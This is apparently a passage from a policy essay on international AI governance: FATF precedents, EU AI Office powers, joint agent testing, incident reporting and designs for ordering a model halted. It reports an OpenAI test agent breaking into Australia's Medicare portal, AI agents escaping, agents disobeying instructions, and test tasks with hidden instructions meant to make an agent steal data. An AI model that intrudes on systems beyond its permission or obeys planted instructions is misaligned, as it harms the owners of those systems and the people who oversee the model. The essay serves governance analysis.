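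Critics say this is a club coercing outsiders. In June 2000 the FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries and territories, and none of the 15 was a member. *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (Sharman 2008) argues that developing countries adopted these rules largely because of outside pressure and imitation, rather than because the rules solved a problem they had. Their parliaments voted on the new laws, but the alternative was losing foreign banks. The FATF has since grey-listed members too, including Türkiye and South Africa. Its 2016 review rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, but the country's other results were strong enough to keep it off the lists.

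Wagman (2026), a former chair of the FATF's risk group, defends the FATF model in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. Wagman concedes that the model is far from perfect but says it changed behaviour on a large scale because the coalition was wide enough to make evasion costly. For AI, Wagman proposes independent panels that would judge companies as well as states, whereas the FATF judges only states. The panels would judge them by real-world outcomes, since technical rules go out of date within months.

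Governments could start a similar body for AI with a declaration, and it could change its standards quickly. Trager notes that the FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. The FATF's method of enforcement would work much less well for AI. Thousands of banks enforce its lists because leaving a small market costs them little and losing access to dollars could ruin them. Few companies could give up American models as easily as a bank can leave a small market. The United States is also the chief enforcer of the financial rules because it controls dollar clearing, but under an AI standard it would be one of the main countries to assess.

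The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft. A similar gap would matter more for AI, because a government's own frontier model could cause harm well beyond the country's borders, while a military plane that ignores civilian standards mostly endangers those near it.

### What the European Union can do to a developer

The EU is the strongest existing case of democracies delegating AI oversight. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act directly against companies that provide general-purpose models. Its AI Office does the work. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate:

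1. The office can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if the EU's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Before using the third power, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers legally binding. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion.

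The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July. The Commission may ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. It may ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, and may require the company to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement.

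Companies get some protection in return. When the Commission chooses an expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the company can object to the choice. A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file but must keep it confidential. EU courts can annul the Commission's decisions, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission. No proposed global AI body has a court or parliament with comparable powers.

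The Commission has had far less influence in practice than these powers suggest. In May 2026, before the powers took effect, it relied on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but that Anthropic had not given the Commission access to Mythos after four or five meetings. The British institute had already tested Mythos, although it had no legal power to demand access.

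The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, so the EU was using its powers on developers from the two leading AI countries, the United States and China.

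The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic had told the European Commission about their models' break-ins before the public heard of them, according to officials cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But in November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had just asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

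Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these cases, because the models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the EU would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission can act after an escape but can do little beforehand about a badly secured test. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader reading, under which the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

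Staffing is another limit. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office also cannot make an American company sell in Europe, so a developer that finds the tests too intrusive can keep a model out of the EU. EU citizens would still be exposed to the effects of its use elsewhere.

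The EU's experience is more encouraging about the law than about capacity. Twenty-seven democracies have agreed on binding powers over some of the world's richest companies, checked by courts and an elected parliament. But they did this within a union that had shared a market and a court for decades, and few of them would give the same powers to a new organisation without those institutions.

### What the joint tests found

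The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 NIST (2026), the parent of the US institute, said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

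By mid-2025 the network had run three joint testing exercises. The third and largest examined AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they did not name the models. *International joint testing exercise*, UK AISI's summary, lists every member except the United States as a participant.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, list 158 tasks, which the institutes prepared in English and translated into eight other languages. They used three kinds of task:

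- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent opens contains hidden instructions to steal data or money. The agent passes if it does the job and ignores them.
- The user's request is vague or unwittingly risky, for example to post a list of messages, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it asks for clarification or leaves the password out.

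Two models acted as agents, and two others graded them. People who knew each language then checked the grades. In English the agents passed about 40 percent of the tasks. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for one agent and 35 percent for the other. Models in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations had reached about 99 percent. The two exercises used different tasks and models, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

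The grading results matter more for an international standard. One grading model disagreed with the human graders on about 23 percent of cases and the other on about 28 percent, and for most languages the models were more lenient than the humans. Suppose human graders pass an agent on 40 percent of its tasks. If the first model disagreed with them on 23 percent of tasks and was more lenient each time, it would give the agent a score of 63 percent. The agent would then meet a treaty requirement of 60 percent that it would fail under human grading.

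Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the part on hacking. They gave two openly available models ten attempts at each task. Making the models' answers more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text the models could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. But the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the tests may have underestimated the models' abilities.

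Agents have improved so much since then that these pass rates are a poor guide to current models, but the problems with the testing methods have persisted. The network's 2026 guidance covers automated tests of what models can do, mostly using existing sets of questions. It leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. This makes it a useful manual for part of the work, but far from a standard for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release.

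In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, calls the testing of multi-agent systems "a mess". If an international body issued safety certificates now, it would be promising more than anyone can measure.

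### Accepting another country's results

Mutual recognition means that one country's authority accepts another's tests or inspections instead of repeating them. The United States and the EU do this for routine inspections of medicine factories. American officials first assessed the inspectorate of every EU member state, and finished in July 2019, more than two years after the two sides signed their updated agreement.

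For AI, recognition would save developers from running similar tests for ten governments and let Kenya use work done in London or Washington. It would also limit how many people handle an unreleased model. But two competent institutes can honestly reach different results. The network recommends in its guidance that evaluators score every model in the same way but be allowed to vary their instructions, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Results also depend on the number of attempts. A model with a 10 percent chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt has a 65 percent chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. One institute could report that the model usually fails, while another reports that it can do the task.

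Governments should therefore start by recognising each other's test measurements, before recognising any conclusions drawn from them. An institute would tell its partners the exact version of the model it tested, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, the scores and the known faults. Each partner could then decide what the evidence meant under its own law. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the Canadian institute recommends this kind of transparency but would withhold dangerous details, such as the contents of biological tests.

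Test questions are a harder case, because once developers have seen them, a good score may only show that the model was trained on them. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the questions are kept away from models so that they cannot be used for training. But secrecy makes it hard for a foreign parliament to check a test. Members could let a few specialists from each institute examine secret questions, as long as nobody shared them with companies.

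### Who gets to test unreleased models

A test is most useful before release, when the developer can still change the model. The institutes' access depends on nationality and goodwill. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, while Britain's access has lapsed once. The network has no right to test anything, and it ran its hacking tests on models that anyone could download.

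Nguyen and colleagues say companies now grant access to their models one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. They propose tying companies' funding for a testing body to access over several years, so that companies could not quietly withdraw either one. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading lab would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

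This is a strong argument against a single international laboratory. A safer arrangement would keep each unreleased model on the developer's premises or in the home country's institute, and bring a few foreign evaluators to it. The home country would have to guarantee their access by law, because it could withdraw a voluntary invitation when relations worsen. China and the United States probably wouldn't accept each other's evaluators. Democracies that already share intelligence might accept each other's, and they could share the results with other countries without sharing the model.

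### Who decides what risk is acceptable

A standard for testing contains judgements about what people should have to put up with, even though it looks technical. In the joint exercise on agents, an agent failed if it refused a harmless request. Suppose an agent receives 100 harmless requests, completes 65 properly, refuses 30 and causes harm in 5. It scores 65 percent under that rule, but would score 95 percent if only harm counted as failure. Both rules are defensible, and the choice between them depends on how much usefulness people would give up for safety.

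DualChem tests models with chemistry questions that could help a student or a poisoner. The models answered most of them, even when they recognised the danger. Here too, whether this is a fault depends on how much a society values open access to chemical knowledge.

Even a rule that sounds absolute leaves some risk. Suppose a standard requires a model to give no dangerous answers in 1,000 trials. A model that passes could still give one up to about 0.3 percent of the time, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If users make a million similar requests a year, that is as many as 3,000 dangerous answers. To lower that limit to 10 a year, evaluators would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Engineers can calculate these numbers, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

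In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone argues that independent agencies can legitimately handle matters of efficiency, where good decisions can leave everyone better off, but that decisions that benefit some people at the expense of others need majority support. Whether to release a model that speeds up medical research but makes a biological attack slightly more likely is a decision of the second kind, because the patients who gain and the people who might die in an attack are mostly different people. Majone's argument therefore supports leaving that decision to elected legislatures.

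Deciding which dangers to test for is political too. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* calls for human rights to be included in the technical specifications and for wider participation in the bodies that write them. Wider participation would help, although campaign groups, like engineers, have no mandate from voters.

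The main objection to letting national legislatures set the acceptable level of risk is that a strict country would still be exposed to models from laxer ones. Legislatures would therefore need to agree on a common minimum, at least for the most serious dangers, and each could then set stricter rules at home. The treaty should explicitly protect their freedom to do so, since trade rules have turned voluntary food standards into something close to an upper limit.

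### Conditions for standards and testing

A democracy can safely let an international body update testing methods by tacit acceptance, meaning that updates take effect unless member states object within a set period, perhaps six months. Parliaments should receive each draft on the same day as governments, and a fifth of the members of either chamber should be able to force a vote. Each legislature should have to vote on the acceptable level of risk and on any new category of danger. Testing methods should also expire after about two years unless member states renew them, because the tests will become inadequate as developers' models advance.

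A state that departs from a standard should have to say so publicly, as states already must in aviation. If its rules are weaker, other members should be free to reject its test results. These rules would give governments a reason to comply without letting the international body give orders to companies. The body's standards should bind companies directly only once it answers to a court and an elected parliament, as only the EU now does.

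The people who write the standards should not run the tests or be paid by AI companies. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies fund shared testing equipment but not the specifications that define what "safe" means. Their proposal suits an international body well because a government could otherwise gain influence over the body by lending it experts from that country's own industry.

Testing requires less delegation than setting standards does. National institutes can do it, provided that each country with frontier developers gives a few foreign evaluators a legal right to take part. The institutes should have people check a sample of the automated grades, and a second institute should repeat some tests chosen at random. The evaluators would report what they measured and how uncertain the results were, but would have no power to approve or block a release.

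## Scientific assessment, incident reporting and orders to halt a model

Evaluators who find that a model is dangerous cannot stop its developer from releasing it. Others must judge what the evidence means, warn the countries at risk and, in an extreme case, order the developer to stop. A panel of scientists needs almost no legal authority to judge evidence, but ordering a developer to stop requires more authority than any other AI safety function.

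### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel On AI Begins Work On Global Impact Study*. The panel reviews existing research, covers only non-military AI and does not tell governments which policies to adopt.

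The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. They serve for three years, independently of any government, institution or company (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

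The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' appointment. It mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. It also warns that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* adds that the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not.

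The panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models themselves. An independent assessment of the evidence is very useful to them and does not commit them to anything.

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, gives governments a larger role. Its scientists write the full report, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. The summary is valuable because a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it later in climate negotiations. But any government can press for cuts. In 2014 delegates removed figures that compared emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries, although they stayed in the full report.

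Governments do not approve the AI panel's text. This arrangement seems right for now, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and under the IPCC's procedure either government could hold up a sentence about its own companies. The disadvantage is that the United States, which opposed the panel from the start, can easily disown its findings. Governments could be more involved without getting a veto if they commented publicly on a draft and the scientists had to respond to the comments.

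### Why advice needs conditions

The membership of a scientific panel matters even if countries can ignore its advice, because advice can acquire legal force later, as the voluntary food standards of the Codex Alimentarius did. If a future treaty required governments to meet whenever the panel found that models had crossed a danger threshold, AI companies and the governments that want to protect them would have a stake in who sat on the panel.

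Secrecy about advisers can also damage trust in good advice. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) withheld the names of the experts on its emergency committee. Critics pointed out that drug companies had paid some of the scientists who had advised the WHO on flu. A later review found no evidence of wrongdoing, but the secrecy had made it hard for the WHO to answer the suspicion.

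An AI panel should publish its members' employers, funding and shareholdings. A single term, perhaps of five years, would protect members' independence better than a renewable term of three, because nobody would need to please a government to be reappointed. The panel should not exclude everyone with industry experience, since company researchers know the newest models best. They could give evidence and check drafts for errors without voting on the text.

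The panel also needs better access to evidence. It relies mainly on what others have published and cannot require companies to disclose information. Twelve days before the panel warned about disobedient AI agents, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had not noticed the break-in by the time of the warning, so the panel could not have known about it.

### The Medicare breach

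Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia runs its statistics portal. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending as part of a test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

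The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that it could run commands on the Medicare portal's server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

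OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia's mailbox for security tips from the public at 2:42 am Canberra time on 10 September. Staff checked this mailbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

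| Period | Days | Cause of the delay | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not found and recorded the breach | Monitoring agents while they work |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI was checking the facts | A deadline for notice |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The warning moved slowly through the government | A contact point with staff on duty at all hours |

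A duty to notify within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward to about 15 August, cutting 26 days from the 92-day delay. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, the longest part of the delay. The Australian government did not detect the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A reporting law therefore also needs to require developers to log and review what their agents do outside the company's own systems, because otherwise a developer that looks less carefully has less to report.

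ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes a security team's time, but OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and the details later.

Six days after the email, the company published a voluntary framework for disclosing such cases. It puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Slow publication makes sense while a security hole is still open, because criminals could learn of it from the news, but the organisation with the hole needs to be told first.

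### Where incident reports should go

In November Albanese said that AI companies would have to report breaches and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that legislation is due in 2027. The plan is less settled than the announcement suggested, because the government review's third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to notify and acknowledged that notification was currently voluntary.

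The Australian plan covers frontier companies that operate in Australia, but an agent can enter an Australian server even if its developer has no customers or staff there. In that case, only the developer's home government can reliably require it to warn the victim. A treaty would address this by having each member require its own developers to warn victims abroad.

Nuclear safety offers a precedent for incident reporting. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify countries that an accident might affect, either directly or through the IAEA. Reports of accidents with nuclear weapons are voluntary. An AI convention would probably have a similar gap for military systems but would still be worth having.

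A workable system might have three steps:

1. Within 72 hours of discovery, the developer tells the affected organisation, that country's AI authority and its own.
2. Within another day, one of the two authorities sends an international office a short summary with the model's version, what it did and whether the developer has stopped it.
3. The office looks for similar cases and tells other members what to search for in their own records.

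The third step is the main reason to involve an international office. One government may see a single strange intrusion, while an office with reports from ten countries can see that the same model caused the intrusions in all ten.

The office should also be able to ask about incidents that nobody has reported to it. The WHO has this power over disease outbreaks. A state must notify it within 24 hours of assessing that an event may become an international emergency, but the WHO can also follow up press reports and ask the state to verify them. An AI office would need the same power because a government might withhold a report that embarrassed its leading company. This is a small grant of monitoring authority, and few constitutions would prohibit it.

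Companies will report more openly if they do not fear that every report will become evidence against them. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on what companies are required to disclose, while still allowing them to investigate independently. The American aviation regulator goes further and usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it confidentially to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

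If Australia promised not to use an AI incident report against OpenAI but shared it with 40 other governments, a prosecutor in any of those countries could still use it. Members would therefore have to honour the promise of the country that first received the report. They should also leave the technical method of a break-in out of shared reports until the victim has repaired the fault, because others could use it to repeat the break-in.

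### The argument for an international power to halt

Incident reports usually arrive after the harm. Supporters of an international power to pause or refuse a model argue that for some dangers this is too late:

1. A dangerous model can harm people in countries that have no authority over its developer.
2. No country with leading developers will stop them for long by itself, because rivals elsewhere would carry on.
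3. Some harm would be impossible to undo, so governments cannot begin negotiating once the danger appears.
4. They should therefore agree in advance on a body that can stop the model.

The Medicare breach supports the first premise, but it is a poor example of the need for a power to refuse releases, because the agent was an internal model that OpenAI was testing and had not released. To prevent such a breach, an international body would need authority over what developers do with models inside their own companies, which is far more intrusive than refusing releases. Most cross-border harm also has remedies other than halting a model. Albanese's government, for example, responded with plans for reporting, independent evaluation and penalties. The first premise justifies a power to halt only where those remedies would come too late or repair too little of the harm.

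AI companies have supplied some of the best evidence for the second. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 call by AI company employees for tools to coordinate a slowdown. Either company could slow down on its own at any time, but it would lose ground to its competitors. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, so the companies might also need a government's permission to slow down together.

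The July call was only for the tools, so it is weaker evidence that companies would obey an international order. A common limit may also appeal to a leading developer because it would preserve that developer's lead.

States do sometimes stop their own companies. In June 2026 the US government halted two models from one developer within hours, but it left the rest of the industry running. This example doesn't refute the second premise for a slowdown of the whole field, but a determined national government may be enough to halt a single dangerous model.

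How much harm a delay would do depends on how the developer distributes the model. Anthropic could switch off Mythos and Fable because they ran on servers it controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model even after an order to halt it, so an international body would have to decide before publication. If a model had already escaped onto other computers, the first hours would matter most, and national police and network operators could act sooner than a council of governments. Extreme urgency therefore supports strong national powers at least as much as international ones.

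The conclusion also assumes that an international body would usually be right, but that body would have the same incomplete tests as everyone else, and its members might disagree about acceptable risk.

### How the United States halted two models alone

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model, on 9 June 2026. The company had tested it with the US government and received approval to release it, according to a person close to the company quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

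In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Anthropic would need a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access, and a violation could bring criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It said that the reported way around Fable's safeguards had revealed a few minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

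David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a very different account. He said the method made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis for the order plausible but the facts unclear.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical about the order's legal basis. One of the provisions the department relied on concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also doubtful that the company exports anything, because users receive the model's answers and not the model itself. A lawsuit made this argument on 23 June. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after the department had withdrawn the controls (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic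 to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

Many people suspected favouritism. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. It did ask OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, as Gold reported, but this was a request, not an order. The suspicion may be unfair, but the public had no good way to tell because the government acted through a confidential letter.

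Even critics of the order accepted that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic wants a statute to set out the process. In MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the power for extraordinary situations but wants it protected from "impulse and political favoritism".

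An international body could have helped here without the power to halt a model. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable could do something that GPT-5.5 could not. Independent evaluators with access to both models could have tested them on the same task and reported the results within days. The US government would still have made the decision, but the results would have made it harder for the government to exaggerate the danger or for Anthropic to play it down.

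### Four designs for an urgent case

Suppose one country's AI institute finds on a Monday that an unreleased American model gives working instructions for making a dangerous virus when users phrase the request a certain way. The developer plans to offer the model on its own servers from Friday. It disputes the finding and says older models give the same answers. Nobody can publish the transcripts because they contain the instructions.

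Governments could give an international body any of four powers for such a case:

| Design | Who sees the secret evidence | If the US government does nothing | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening states | Officials with security clearance | The release goes ahead | A wasted meeting |
| Public recommendation | The head of the body and a few advisers | The release goes ahead, but other states may block the model | Lost sales and reputation |
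| Order that needs national confirmation | The advisers and national authorities | The model stays out of the countries that confirm | A delay in those countries |
| Binding order | The panel that decides, and a court on appeal | The developer must stop if American courts enforce the order | A delay everywhere |

Whichever design they choose, they should require stronger evidence for longer halts. Suppose a two-week delay costs $300 million and an attack would cost $100 billion. The delay is worth it if it has more than a 0.3 percent chance of preventing the attack, while a year's halt that costs $10 billion needs a chance above 10 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why Monday's tests might justify a short pause and fall far short of justifying a ban.

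If older models give the same instructions, delaying this one would do almost nothing to prevent an attack, however terrible the attack would be. Evaluators should therefore compare the models first, which they could probably do by Tuesday evening.

#### Convening states

The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models would give an institution this power when a model crosses a threshold. In the example, its head could call a meeting for Wednesday. The institution could tell all governments that a model had crossed the threshold but show the evidence only to a few specialists with clearance, because inviting every UN member to read the transcripts would be reckless.

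The meeting could not stop the release, but governments would have two days to prepare. They might, for example, ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. The US government would also have to explain to its allies why it was letting the release go ahead. A democracy gives up almost nothing by agreeing to this, as long as the body's staff can call a meeting without the home government's permission.

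#### A public recommendation

The WHO's emergency declarations are the closest precedent. Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general asks a committee of experts whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", consults the affected state and then decides. The director-general can recommend non-binding measures, which lapse after three months unless renewed.

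The procedure can be quick, though experts often disagree. The committee on the new coronavirus was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, but the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January, after it had met again. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox, although nine of the mpox committee's 15 members were against it. Governments don't always follow the WHO's advice, and many restricted travel in early 2020 although it had advised them not to.

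An AI body could follow the same steps in a few days. Its head would consult specialists on Tuesday, hear from the developer on Wednesday and recommend on Thursday that countries keep the model off their markets for two weeks. Britain, Japan or the EU could then act under their own laws.

Secrecy makes this harder than in a disease outbreak, where doctors everywhere can see patients and judge the danger. With AI, the public would have to trust the experts. An announcement might also encourage malicious users to try the model as soon as it came out. The body should say what kind of danger it has found but not how to trigger it, name the experts who agreed and disagreed, and promise to publish more once the developer has fixed the fault. A mistaken recommendation could still cost the company a great deal, so the company should be able to publish its reply at the same time.

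#### An order that national authorities confirm

Under this design, the body would issue an order on Wednesday, and each national authority would have 48 hours to confirm or refuse it. The order would apply only where the national authority confirmed it. If Britain and the EU confirmed it but the United States refused, the developer could still serve American customers on Friday but not British or European ones.

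An order from an American agency would be much stronger legally than a direct international order. The agency would act under an American statute, and an American judge could examine the secret evidence in a closed hearing, as could the company's lawyers if they had clearance. But Congress would have to pass the statute first, because the June dispute showed how uncertain the government's existing powers are.

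The treaty must also specify what happens if an authority does not answer. Treating silence as consent would let an international order bind an American company without any American official's approval, which would raise the constitutional objections again. Letting the order lapse in that country is safer, provided the government must publish its reasons within a week. A government could still confirm orders against companies it disliked and refuse those against its favourites, but a public record of its decisions would make the pattern visible.

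#### A binding order

Litigation could delay a binding order, even though it looks like the fastest design. If a model were due for release on Friday and a small panel issued an order on Wednesday requiring the company to comply by Thursday, the developer would ask an American court to suspend the order the same day. It could raise the constitutional objections about appointments and nondelegation, and complain, as Kadi did, that it had not seen the evidence. The judge would have to resolve questions that the Supreme Court has never settled before the release date.

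If the US government agreed that the model was dangerous, it could confirm a nonbinding order, so a binding one would add very little. A binding order would matter only if the government objected. It would then depend on American courts to enforce a foreign body's decision against the wishes of the elected government, on evidence that voters could not see. A constitutional democracy has good reason to refuse that, and a government such as China's would be even less likely to allow it.

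The European Union is the exception, because its courts and elected parliament can check the European Commission's restrictions on AI models. Until a wider body has similar institutions, governments that want the power to halt a model within days should create it in national law and use the international body to test the evidence and coordinate their decisions.
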